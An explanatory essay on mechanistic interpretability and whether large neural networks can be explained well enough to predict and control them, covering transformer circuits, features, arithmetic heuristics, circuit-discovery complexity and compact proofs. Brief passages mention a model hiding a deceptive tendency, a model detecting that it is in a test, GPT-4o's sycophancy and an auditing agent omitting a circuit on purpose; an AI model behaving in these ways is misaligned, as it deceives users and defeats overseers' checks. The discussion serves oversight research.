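# Whether large neural networks can be explained well enough to predict and control them

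## What it means to explain a neural network

A neural network is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers. A training procedure sets these numbers automatically. It starts from random values and adjusts them slightly, over many examples, until the function's outputs are close to the desired ones. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, contain billions of these numbers, and the largest contain hundreds of billions or more.

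Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how trained networks arrive at their outputs. Mechanistic interpretability looks for the causes inside the network. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) connects the word "mechanistic" to its meaning in the philosophy of science, where explaining a phenomenon means identifying the parts, what each does, and how their organisation produces the result. On this view, even a reliable correlation between inputs and outputs would not be enough.

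Much of the interest in explaining neural networks comes from concerns about safety. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, contrasts language models with ordinary software, which does what a person programmed it to do. He borrows co-founder Chris Olah's description of these systems as grown more than built. Their developers therefore struggle to predict harmful behaviour or rule it out. How much an explanation would help with that depends on how detailed it has to be and what someone wants to do with it.

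### From text to the next token

Most language models are transformers, a type of neural network. Given some text, the network's only output is a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Ordinary software then picks a token using those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again, repeating these steps to produce long answers.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe what happens in a single run. In simplified form:

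1. A table converts each token into a vector, meaning a list of numbers. The list has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.
2. An attention layer moves information between positions in the text. It contains several attention heads that work in parallel. Each head computes how much weight to give every position up to the current one, mixes the vectors at those positions accordingly, and adds a transformed version of the mix to the current vector.
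3. An MLP layer (for "multilayer perceptron") then processes each position separately. It consists of neurons. A neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the results, and passes the total through a simple non-linear function, which in the plainest case replaces negative totals with zero. The layer adds its result to the vector too.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat many times. GPT-3, a model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 layers.
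5. A final table turns the last vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities.

The numbers in the tables, heads and neurons are the parameters, or weights, which stay fixed after training. The numbers the network computes as it runs are activations, which change with every prompt. Each layer adds its output to a running total, which Elhage and colleagues call the residual stream, so its contribution remains available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it.

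Very small transformers show what a finished explanation can look like. Take out all the layers and keep only the first table, $W_E$, and the last, $W_U$. The whole model is now

$$T = W_U W_E$$

which is a grid with one entry for each pair of tokens. Nothing moves between positions, so the model can only guess the next token from the present one, and the best the grid can do is approximate how often each token follows each other token in ordinary text. That accounts for the entire model. The same term survives inside larger transformers, where it seems to help with leftovers that no general rule of grammar covers, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

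Elhage and colleagues then put one attention layer back. Multiplying out the equation gives the pair grid again plus a term for each head, each a separate path from input to output. The head terms amount to tables of patterns of the form "A … B C", in which an earlier A and a current B change the probability that C comes next. With two attention layers, a new kind of head appears that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of whatever followed it. These "induction heads" explain much of how such small models pick up patterns from their prompt. But Elhage and colleagues left MLP layers out of these toy models, partly because they had made much less progress in understanding them, and in GPT-3 an MLP layer follows every attention layer.

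### Features, circuits and the tools for finding them

Neurons were the obvious place to start looking for meaningful parts. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, and found neurons that respond to curves, each at its own orientation. They tested the label "curve detector" in seven ways. Images that they optimised to excite such a neuron showed curves. The photographs that excited it most contained curves, and synthetic drawings of curves also excited it. When they rotated a photograph, one neuron gradually stopped firing and the neuron for the next orientation started. The weights leading into the neuron could be understood as a procedure for detecting curves, and later neurons that used its output detected shapes such as circles and spirals. Finally, they set weights by hand based on their understanding, and the handmade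 version behaved much like the original.

Even with this much evidence about one small family of neurons, Olah and colleagues acknowledged that some other rare stimulus might also activate the neurons, and that they did not know what many of the smaller weights were for.

A curve detector picks out a feature, which is a property of the input, or of the model's own processing, that activations represent. A feature often corresponds to a direction, meaning a weighted combination of neurons, rather than to a single neuron. The word "feature" has no settled definition. Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, considers several and finds fault with the usual ones. Defining features as properties that people can name excludes any that people have no concept for. If any function of the input counts, then an arbitrary blend of "car" and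 "cat" is as good a feature as "car". Williams and colleagues point out that researchers use "feature" both for the component inside the model and for the thing in the world that it represents, so "the Golden Gate Bridge feature" might mean a direction in activation space or the bridge itself.

A circuit is a set of connected components that carries out one identifiable computation. Amodei gives the example of a language model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model activates a "Dallas" feature, which triggers a "Texas" feature, which combines with "capital" to produce "Austin".

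Many neurons do not stand for one thing. InceptionV1, for example, has a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. They make the connections in a network harder to interpret, because if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 possible relationships. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) disputes the evidence that *Zoom In* gave for this hypothesis.

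If features overlap, researchers have to separate them before studying them. They do this with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite the first one's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. They hope each entry corresponds to one feature. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a wider plan to break a network into components that are easier to understand than the whole, then reason from the components back up to the whole. According to Amodei, Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, but even a small model may contain a billion or more. Those figures suggest that Anthropic found perhaps 3 percent of the model's features.

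Researchers often use two simpler tools, probes and ablation. A probe is a small classifier trained to read some property from a model's activations, such as whether a statement is true. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information, but the model may not use it. Ablation gives better evidence about what causes the model's output. Researchers remove a component, or replace its activation with a neutral value, and see how the output changes.

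### Why access to the numbers is not enough

Some companies publish the parameters of their models. Anyone with enough storage can download an open-weight model such as Qwen3-32B, read any of its roughly 32 billion parameters, and record every activation for any prompt. Neuroscientists have no comparable access to a brain, but this access alone doesn't explain the model. Nelson Elhage, writing on the blog Made of Bugs, compares the situation to having a large unknown program without its source code. One can follow the execution step by step, but an explanation would describe the algorithm in terms that help a person predict what the model will do.

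The philosopher Kathleen Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, offers a way to say exactly what is missing. Creel distinguishes three things that a person might know about a computer system:

- Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm the system follows, as a set of high-level rules for turning inputs into outputs.
- Structural transparency is knowing how the code carries out that algorithm. Two programs can implement the same algorithm with quite different parts.
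- Run transparency is knowing what happened on one particular occasion, including the hardware and the data. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of a balloon-borne telescope, and no amount of studying the algorithm or the code would reveal that.

Run transparency is easy to get for a downloaded language model, since the owner can log everything. Structural transparency is limited, because the owner can inspect every connection, but a wiring diagram of millions of tiny, similar units does not show how they work together. The owner mostly lacks functional transparency. Creel makes this point about image classifiers. Someone with the weights and the input could trace each neuron's response and work out the final label, and would still not know why the network got the answer right or how much each neuron contributed. Knowing the training algorithm, which textbooks describe, does not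 help much, because training produces a different algorithm that nobody has written down.

The philosopher Paul Humphreys suggested that a computation would in principle become transparent if it were slowed down until a person could examine each step. Creel replies that checking every step of a long enough computation would take more than a human lifetime, and that a person who did check them all might still not see how they interact to produce the result. Any definition that requires only a trace from one input to one output has a related problem. Some paths through a program are trivially short, such as the path that leads straight to an error message, and a person who followed one of those would learn very little about the rest of the program.

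Creel also argues that a person can have any one of the three kinds of transparency without the others, and that one alone can be enough for a given purpose. The example is LIME, which explains a single decision of a classifier by fitting a much simpler model to the classifier's behaviour on similar inputs. For a medical system, it might show that sneezing and headache, without fatigue, pointed to flu. Doctors can use such explanations, which may also expose strange correlations, such as toe injuries counting as evidence of short-sightedness. But the medical system never performed the simple calculation that LIME displays, so engineers who wanted to know how the system actually reaches its diagnoses would need something else.

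### Reverse engineering as the original aim

Mechanistic interpretability began by aiming for the most demanding kind of explanation, a complete one. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues asked what would happen if researchers seriously studied every neuron, and even every weight, and spent thousands of hours tracing the connections. They compared the change to the arrival of the microscope in biology. A year later, Elhage and colleagues said they aimed to reverse-engineer transformer language models, much as a programmer might turn a compiled binary (the machine-readable form of a program) back into readable source code. They added that they were very far from doing this for a modern model. The 2024 review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* still defines the field by the goal of completely specifying a network's computation, possibly in a form as explicit as pseudocode.

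Olah's 2022 essay compares a neural network to a compiled computer program. The parameters correspond to the program, the architecture to the processor that runs it, the activations to the contents of memory, and a neuron or feature direction to a variable. The number of possible inputs to a language model grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions, so nobody could understand the model by going through them all. Programs can also have too many inputs to go through, but programmers understand them by reading the code, which is a finite description that covers every input. A network's parameters are also a finite description, but to read them one has to know what the activations on either side of each parameter mean, just as the line "y = x + 5" means little to someone who does not know what x and y are. Olah therefore regards finding features as arguably the central task.

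Olah expected reverse-engineering a neural network to be at least as hard as reverse-engineering a large, complicated program. In the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah suggests starting with parts of a network and slowly extending them.

The analogy looks weak in one respect, because a trained network never had source code. A compiled program usually did, so the person reverse-engineering it knows that a readable version can exist. Neuroexplicit's *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) provides some evidence that readable versions of trained networks can exist too. RASP is a small programming language whose operations match what transformers can do. Researchers could already compile any RASP program into a transformer, but had no way to do the reverse. The new method extracts readable RASP code from some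 trained transformers that still work on inputs longer than those they trained on. This suggests that at least some networks that nobody programmed contain simple programs, but it doesn't show that a model that writes essays does.

### What people want an explanation for

The most ambitious goal is to explain all of a model's behaviour and computation. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends this goal, but two prominent teams have moved towards nearer-term safety problems, one at Google DeepMind (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*) and one at Anthropic (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

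Anyone who has a copy of a model can find out what it does with a given prompt by running it, without understanding it. An explanation becomes useful for prediction when running the model is not an option, either because there are too many possible prompts to try or because the situation of interest is out of distribution, meaning unlike anything in the tests.

The aim of control is to change what a model does. Anthropic amplified the Golden Gate Bridge feature in one of its models, which then brought up the bridge even in unrelated conversations. It did this while most of the model's features were still unmapped. This control was crude, and making a model keep mentioning a bridge is easier than making it reliably honest.

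Another goal is assurance that something is absent, such as a hidden tendency in a model to deceive its users. Anthropic's interpretability team says it wants to identify problems that are hard to see from the outside, such as a model whose stated reasoning differs from what it is really doing. A partial explanation can be enough to find one such problem if it covers the right part of the model. Showing that there are none is harder, because the claim also covers inputs nobody has tried and components nobody has examined. Amodei makes the same point about jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Developers can currently find them only by experiment, whereas a good enough view of the model's inside might allow developers to block all of them systematically. Similarly, seven kinds of evidence established what the curve detector neurons usually respond to, but could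 not exclude a rare exception.

These uses may well need different amounts of detail. A description good enough for steering a model might be far too coarse to show that the model is safe, and some kinds of assurance may need much less than a complete account.

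## Arguments that large models are too complex to explain completely

Nobody has fully explained a large language model, and some researchers think nobody ever will. Some argue that a full explanation would be too large for a person to hold in mind, others that finding one would take too much work or that having one might not help much. An argument against one kind of explanation may not apply to another, so it matters exactly what each argument rules out.

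### A terabyte model and a one-paragraph explanation

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and co-author Laura Hiscott make an argument from size in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). It runs roughly like this:

1. An explanation that people can work with has to be short, ideally short enough to fit in a person's short-term memory.
2. The weights contain everything that makes an advanced model capable, and they fill a file of terabytes.
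3. If a paragraph could capture how the model behaves, developers could probably build a vastly smaller model that did the same job, and would not have needed the large one.
4. So it is unlikely that any explanation people can work with captures how the model behaves.

A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, about two billion times as much as a paragraph of about one kilobyte. A kilobyte is 8,000 bits, so there are at most $2^{8000}$ different paragraphs of that size, while a two-terabyte file can take $2^{1.6 \times 10^{13}}$ different forms. If every possible model of that size were described by one such paragraph, almost every model would share its description with an enormous number of others.

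File size overstates how much there is to explain. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, changes the file but leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. Engineers can also compress many networks, but only so far. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) reports that image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, do not readily compress below about 100,000 free parameters. At two bytes each, these would take up 200 kilobytes. A person could read that much ordinary text in an evening, but the paper stresses that people cannot understand the compressed networks in any meaningful sense. It adds that even the simple networks that recognise handwritten digits resist compression into a form people can read.

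Step 3's assumption that an explanation must be able to replace the model seems too strict, judging by the transformer with no layers that Elhage and colleagues analysed. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, its grid of token pairs has 2.5 billion entries, and no summary will reproduce them. But anyone who knows that the grid approximates how often one token follows another can look up any entry and understand what it means.

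Hendrycks and Hiscott quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if simple rules were enough to determine whether an image contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved ages ago. That is a good reason to doubt that anyone will replace a network that detects pedestrians with a few rules. But a person who asks why a self-driving car braked usually has a narrower question that could be answered in a sentence, such as whether the network responded to a pedestrian or to a shadow on the road.

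Some short answers take a lot of work to justify. For example, showing that a model would never help someone build a weapon might require examining most of the model. The argument from size is therefore much stronger against some uses of an explanation than others. It is also a good reason to think nobody will hold a complete explanation of a large model in their head at once. Programmers don't hold an operating system's source code in their heads either. They look up the part they need, which works as long as that part makes sense without the rest.

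### Rare cases

Hendrycks and Hiscott's second objection applies even to a short explanation that is right most of the time. They argue that much of a model's complexity handles situations in which no simple rule gives the right answer. A summary keeps the main patterns but omits these situations, where the risks often arise. Hendrycks and Hiscott quote the psychologist Bob Rehder, who wrote that looking for explanations leads learners towards general patterns, so "explanation may be detrimental in domains where exceptions are common."

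Arithmetic is a useful test because addition has a short, exact rule. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for such a rule inside four language models and did not find one. To find which components mattered, they gave the models prompts such as "226 − 68 =", replaced one component's activation with its activation from a prompt with a different answer, and measured how far the probabilities shifted from the first answer towards the second. In Llama3-8B, Meta's eight-billion-parameter model, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position. MLP layers in the second half of the network then raise the score of the correct answer.

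Nikankin and colleagues tested this circuit by replacing the activation of every component outside it with that component's average over all the arithmetic prompts. Let $NL$ be the score of the correct answer divided by the highest score of any token. The circuit's faithfulness is then

$$F = \frac{NL(\text{circuit}) - NL(\text{nothing})}{NL(\text{whole model}) - NL(\text{nothing})}$$

where "nothing" stands for a model with every component set to its average. A value of 1 would mean that the circuit does as well as the whole model. It scored 0.96.

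In the later MLP layers, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5 percent) were enough to get the arithmetic right. Most follow narrow rules. One neuron in layer 24 is active for subtractions with answers between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond when a number is even or in a certain range. No single rule picks out 158 as the answer to 226 − 68, but many of the rules that apply raise its score slightly, and it ends up with the highest score. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". For each of the four operations, they examined the 3,200 most important neurons and matched 91 percent to at least one rule. They counted a match when the prompts that activated the neuron overlapped by more than 60 percent with the prompts the rule covers.

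An experiment also confirmed that the rules matter. Switching off all the neurons for one type of rule lowered accuracy on the sums it covers by an average of 29 points, from 95 percent, and lowered accuracy on other sums by less. Accuracy didn't fall further mostly because several other rules still pushed towards the right answer.

The short explanation that Llama3-8B adds using a "bag of heuristics" doesn't let a person predict which sums it will get wrong. Nikankin and colleagues tested whether the model fails when too few rules apply, but in a sample of 50 wrong sums and 50 correct ones, the wrong sums had more applicable neurons on average. However, the neurons' total contribution towards the correct answer was slightly smaller for the wrong sums. Calculating that total for a particular sum requires examining the individual neurons, including some that stay inactive even when their rule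 applies. The 0.96 doesn't cover these failures either, because it was measured only on sums the model gets right. Hendrycks and Hiscott seem to be correct here that the short explanation leaves out the exceptions.

The way these models tokenize numbers may partly explain this. Llama3-8B treats each number up to 1,000 as a single token, so it doesn't receive the separate digits that the school method uses. Nikankin and colleagues say models that tokenize each digit separately might do arithmetic differently.

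A summary of a model has to leave something out, but it can keep the rare cases. An engineer worried about one dangerous behaviour could ignore nearly everything the model does in ordinary conversation and describe only the components involved in that behaviour. This works for dangers that someone has already thought of, but is much less help with unforeseen ones.

Networks don't always rely on many special cases. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) discusses "grokking", in which a network that has apparently only memorised its training examples suddenly starts to get new ones right. Its description length, roughly the size of the shortest full description of it, typically falls at the same time, as if a general rule had replaced the memorised cases. So the number of special cases may depend on the network and on how long it trained. But when Nikankin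 and colleagues traced the training of another model, Pythia-6.9B, they found that the earliest version they examined that was good at arithmetic already relied mostly on heuristics. The final set of heuristics built up gradually, with no sign that a general method was taking over.

### Whether anything is faster than running the model

Even with a full list of the heuristics and their exceptions, working through it for one sum might take as long as running the model. *The limited upside of interpretability*, a 2022 essay, makes a general argument from this kind of worry. An astronomer can calculate where the Earth will be millions of years from now without waiting for it to get there. A system is computationally irreducible if no simplified model can skip the steps in between like this, so the only way to learn the system's future state is to let it run.

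The essay argues by analogy with ecosystems and brains, which seem to be irreducible, partly because they have so many interacting parts and partly because they can enter states that nobody could have listed in advance. Advanced AI agents acting in an environment would resemble them in these respects. The most efficient way to predict such an agent would therefore be to run it in exactly that environment, and data about its internals would offer no shortcut. As a warning, the essay cites the Human Brain Project, a $1.6 billion attempt to simulate a brain from the bottom up, which it considers a failure.

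The essay calls the irreducibility of such agents plausible but does not prove it for any network. A language model also does a limited amount of computation for each token, and running it for a single answer takes seconds, so a shortcut may save little. If the argument is right, it mainly rules out detailed forecasts of what an agent will do over thousands of steps in a situation that nobody can reproduce beforehand, which is where an explanation would have helped most.

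People could still explain an irreducible system's behaviour afterwards, which ecologists quoted in the essay say is often easy to do for ecosystems. They could also know exactly how the system works. Programmers understand every step of a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles a file into a short code, but this complete explanation gives them almost no help in predicting the code for a new file, so they have to run the function to find out.

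Coarser predictions could also be possible without a complete explanation. Erik, a commenter on the essay, gave the example of AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing program. Nobody can predict its moves without running it, but someone who roughly knew how it worked could predict that it would win. Erik also imagined that researchers might find a computation inside a model that checks whether the model is still in a test environment. This would be important to know, even though it would not let them predict any particular output. The essay accepts that coarse models can make reliable predictions, but says those predictions are likely to be narrow. A narrow prediction may still be enough if it covers what someone needs to know.

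*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) responds to the claim that as systems grow more complex, faithful explanations of them become too complex to use. Potts points out that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built. They should therefore be much easier to understand than living things, and biologists don't seem discouraged by the difficulty of their work.

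Determinism does not answer the argument from irreducibility, because a deterministic system such as the hash function can still be unpredictable. A network is a closed system when it processes a fixed prompt, but not when it runs as an agent that browses the web. Potts's point about how accessible networks are is stronger, because researchers can repeat an experiment on a network exactly, as often as they like, which biologists cannot do with an animal. Potts presents this as a reason to look for better methods rather than as evidence that current ones work, and concedes that interpretability has not come close to making AI safer. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic in 2025, developers found and fixed the problem without analyzing circuits, as far as is publicly known.

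### Understanding the training instead of the weights

People only partly designed and built these networks. Lillicrap and Kording point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. People understand those lines well and teach them in courses. Training then produces millions of weights, and nobody can explain in similar terms how they tell a cat from a dog.

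Lillicrap and Kording think this gap may be permanent. They argue that, as far as anyone knows, people need a compact description to understand something. But a system that copes with a complicated world must contain a lot of information about that world, and most of this information can't be compressed. A compact description of the trained weights would leave out too much to work. People can compactly describe the architecture, the objective (the measure that training tries to improve) and the learning rule, and point to the data.

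They illustrate this with games. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. For Go, they estimate about $10^{1600}$ reasonably probable games, from 800 moves with 100 options each. A rule that eliminated half of them would still leave about $10^{1599.7}$. People have long tried to reduce Go to instruction books, largely without success. Everyday knowledge is similar. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that they are red in a famous song. No general principle would let anyone work these facts out.

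Llama3-8B uses thousands of narrow rules to add numbers, even though the rules of addition are short. So a complicated world can't be the only reason trained networks are complicated.

The balloon example also doesn't separate the facts a network stores from the way it stores them. One page can explain how an encyclopedia's entries and cross-references work, even though it can't hold everything the encyclopedia says. If a network stores facts about balloons in the same way as facts about kites, one description of the mechanism could cover both. Lillicrap and Kording allow for something like this when they say researchers might one day find an intermediate language in which programmers could write a powerful network directly instead of training it. The curve detectors that Olah and colleagues set by hand a year later are a very small example.

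The training recipe is valuable for building the next model, but less so for finding out whether a particular model will mislead its users. Lillicrap and Kording are right that the weights of a finished network would be of little use for building the next one to someone who had no idea how the network learned. But two training runs can follow the same code, start from different random values and end up with different weights, and nobody could tell from the recipe how the resulting models differ.

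Lillicrap and Kording write that it may become possible to understand trained networks, though perhaps only future AI systems more capable than people could do so. They also suggest looking for ways to prove that such understanding is impossible, if it is.

### The cost of finding the smallest circuit

No such proof exists for explanation in general, but there are proofs about circuits. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) turned researchers' questions about circuits into precise computational problems and worked out how hard they are to solve. One question is whether a network contains a circuit below a given size that produces the same output as the whole network on a given input.

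A network with 300 neurons has $2^{300}$ possible circuits, or about $10^{90}$, so trying them all is hopeless. That doesn't make the problem hard by itself, because a clever method might avoid most of the search. To show that a fast method is unlikely to exist, Adolfi and colleagues connected the question to a famous hard problem, which is to find a clique, for example a group of people at a party who all know each other. They showed how to turn any party into a neural network. To look for three people who all know each other, the network has:

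- one input neuron, which is switched on and activates a neuron for each guest;
- a neuron for each pair of guests who know each other, which adds up the signals from those two guests and subtracts 1, so that it is active only if both are in the circuit;
- one output neuron, which adds up the signals from the pairs and subtracts 2, so that it is active only if at least three pairs are in the circuit.

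When the output of the full network is on, we can ask whether some circuit of at most eight neurons also switches it on. The circuit needs the input neuron, the output neuron and three pair neurons, which leaves room for three guest neurons. Three guests can supply three pairs only if they all know each other, so the circuit exists exactly when the party contains the clique. Finding a clique of three is easy, but the same construction works for cliques of any size. A fast method for finding the smallest circuit would therefore give a fast method for finding cliques of any size, and nobody knows one.

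The conclusion that no fast method exists depends on unproven assumptions, the best known of which is P ≠ NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows like a polynomial in the input size $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly. Most experts believe P ≠ NP, which means that some problems in NP are not in P.

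| Task | What Adolfi and colleagues showed | Assumption needed to rule out a fast method |
|---|---|---|
| Find the smallest circuit that matches the network on one input | NP-complete, so among the hardest problems in NP | P ≠ NP |
| Find the smallest circuit that matches it on every input | Complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class that contains NP | P ≠ NP |
| Find a small circuit for one input in a shallow network | W[1]-hard | FPT ≠ W[1] |
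| Solve the hard problems with a random method or one that is occasionally wrong | No fast method | Further standard conjectures |
| Find a "quasi-minimal" circuit | A fast method exists | None |

Finding a circuit that matches the network on every input is harder than finding one that matches on a single input, because even checking a proposed circuit is difficult. A network with 100 yes-or-no inputs has about $10^{30}$ possible input combinations. Assurance depends on a match on every input, since a match on one is weak evidence of a match on the others.

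The third row concerns whether the search becomes manageable if the circuit is small. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable (FPT) if a computer can solve it in about $f(k) \cdot n^c$ steps, where $k$ is the quantity that stays small, $n$ is the size of the input and $c$ is a constant. The number of steps may grow very quickly with $k$, but it stays reasonable as $n$ grows. Experts believe that W[1]-hard problems cannot be solved this way. Adolfi and colleagues showed that finding circuits is W[1]-hard even when the network has only four layers and no connection weight is larger than 1.

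In October 2026 OpenAI refuted a related assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). It concerned 3-SAT, a logic problem that is NP-complete, and said that for some constant $c > 0$ every method needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps for $n$ variables. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm, for a formula with $m$ clauses, as

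$$(n+m)^{O(1)} \, 2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}$$

The exponent eventually drops below any fixed multiple of $n$, which is enough to refute ETH. The running time is still far above any polynomial.

The NP-completeness result does not depend on ETH. *An Invitation to "Fine-grained Complexity of NP-Complete Problems"* (Nederlof, 2026) explains that P ≠ NP means any method for an NP-complete problem takes more than polynomial time in the worst case, but does not determine how much more. ETH implied more specific limits, for example that no method for finding cliques of size $k$ could do much better than trying every group of $k$ nodes. People can no longer use ETH to argue that the search for circuits must be that slow.

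The new algorithm weakens the support for the hardness result in the third row but does not overturn it. *On W[1]-Hardness as Evidence for Intractability* (2018) describes FPT ≠ W[1] as the counterpart of P ≠ NP for problems of this kind. It also notes that if FPT and W[1] were equal, 3-SAT would have an algorithm faster than ETH allows. Belief in ETH was therefore a reason to believe FPT ≠ W[1]. The new algorithm removes that reason, but it does not show that FPT equals W[1], because the implication does not hold in reverse.

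None of this makes circuits easier to find in practice. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm is just an exhaustive search on any input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store.

The hardness results concern the worst case, meaning that no method is fast on every network. Trained networks do not have to encode such hard problems, and may be easier to explain. Adolfi and colleagues consider this possibility but think the evidence so far is against it. Redundancy might help, because a circuit is easier to find when many different ones can produce the same behaviour. But researchers would then have several competing explanations and no obvious way to choose between them.

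The difficulty also comes largely from insisting on the smallest circuit. A quasi-minimal circuit only has to reproduce the behaviour and contain at least one neuron that it can't do without. Researchers can find one by removing neurons one at a time until the output changes, then putting the last one back. The circuit may contain many unnecessary neurons, but Adolfi and colleagues suggest that such circuits could still be good enough for some kinds of prediction and control. Nikankin and colleagues learned something from their arithmetic circuit without a guarantee that it was the smallest possible. Practical methods also increasingly need less computation. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) presents *CircuitLasso*, a method whose computation grows only with about the square of the number of places it examines in the model.

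### When an AI system holds the explanation

People may not have to do the searching themselves or remember the result. Barez's *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, a research agenda that reports no results, proposes a system in which an AI agent investigates a model and experts question it. In its main example, a doctor asks why a medical model suggested a diagnosis. The agent forms hypotheses about which components were responsible, tests them and reports back in medical terms. The doctor can start with a general description and ask for more detail where something looks wrong. If there is a mistake, the agent edits the model and checks for side effects.

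This avoids the problem of size, because nobody has to read the whole explanation. Adolfi and colleagues similarly describe circuits as "efficiently queriable", meaning that people could consult them for one answer at a time. But it is unclear who would understand the model. The doctor understands one answer, and the agent, which is itself built on a large neural network that nobody can fully explain, holds the rest of the explanation. No single engineer understands all of an airliner either, but each part usually has someone who understands it.

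Barez judges an explanation by whether it helps an expert notice the model's mistakes, which doesn't require understanding the whole model. In one example, a patient has a cough and feels breathless after a long flight, and the model suggests a lung infection. The agent reports that the features related to air travel were inactive. Barez takes this to mean that the model failed to account for jet lag. A doctor who knows that breathlessness after a long flight can be a sign of a blood clot in the lung might see from the report that the model had missed something more serious, but the report wouldn't help someone without that knowledge.

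People can also test explanations they could not have found themselves. If an agent claims that certain neurons produce a behaviour, anyone with access to the model can ablate them and see whether the behaviour disappears. But these tests cover only the claims the agent makes. If the agent left out an important circuit, by mistake or on purpose, all its claims could still pass.

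## What full understanding would be, and how to measure it

Judging whether an explanation is complete requires a measure that gets worse when the explanation leaves something out. Researchers have proposed several such measures and tried them on networks small enough that a complete explanation seemed achievable.

### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

One proposal is to judge an explanation by how much it shortens a mathematical proof about the network. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers, each from different random starting values, to pick out the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one attention head and no MLP layers. Their average accuracy over all possible inputs was 99.92 percent.

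Each proof shows that a particular network's accuracy is at least some number $b$. It consists of a program that calculates $b$ from the weights, and an argument that the program never gives a number above the true accuracy, whatever weights it receives. The length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations the program performs. A proof that accuracy is at least 0 percent requires no computation but is useless. A program that runs the network on all $64^4$ inputs (about 17 million) gives the exact accuracy but takes about 140 trillion operations.

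An explanation makes something in between possible. In these networks, the attention head gives each number about 3.4 times the weight of the number one below it. It then copies the numbers to the output in proportion to their weights, so the network usually answers with the largest.

| What the proof uses | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Values left to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (runs every input) | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% | $2^{30}$ |
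| The division of the network into separate paths | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% | $2^{14}$ |
| Most of the explanation | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% | $2^{13}$ |
| The same, without one algebraic trick | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% | $2^{13}$ |

The second proof uses the fact that if one of these transformers is right on the relevant inputs with at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other), it is also right on inputs that mix them. This makes the proof about four million times shorter. The third proof also uses the fact that attention depends almost entirely on a number's size, so all sufficiently small numbers can be treated together. The last column gives the number of values that someone would still have to measure to describe the network's behaviour, assuming the explanation is right.

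A more accurate explanation gave a better guarantee even for proofs of the same length. Proofs that assumed attention depends on size guaranteed higher accuracy for those of the 151 networks in which it depended more purely on size. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents compact proofs as a way to test any explanation of a network's mechanism, however researchers found it. The guarantee also depends on how skilfully someone writes the proof, as the last two rows show, so a poor guarantee does not prove that the explanation is poor.

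### Why worst-case errors add up

The 70 percent guarantee applies to networks that are right 99.9 percent of the time. Most of the gap comes from the parts that the explanation treats as noise. A proof has to hold whatever those parts do, so it must assume that they lower accuracy as much as possible.

For example, the sum of a hundred unrelated errors, each either +1 or −1, is typically about 10 in size but can reach 100. A proof has to allow for 100 unless it shows that the errors can't all have the same sign. In a network, the errors also pass through further multiplications, which can widen the gap between the typical and worst cases.

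Gross and colleagues had this problem even with one layer. The attention scores come from multiplying several grids of weights together, and a simple approximation of each grid had only a small error. But the worst-case combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof could no longer guarantee anything useful. Multiplying out the full grids would have solved the problem but made the proof longer. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why errors don't build up across layers.

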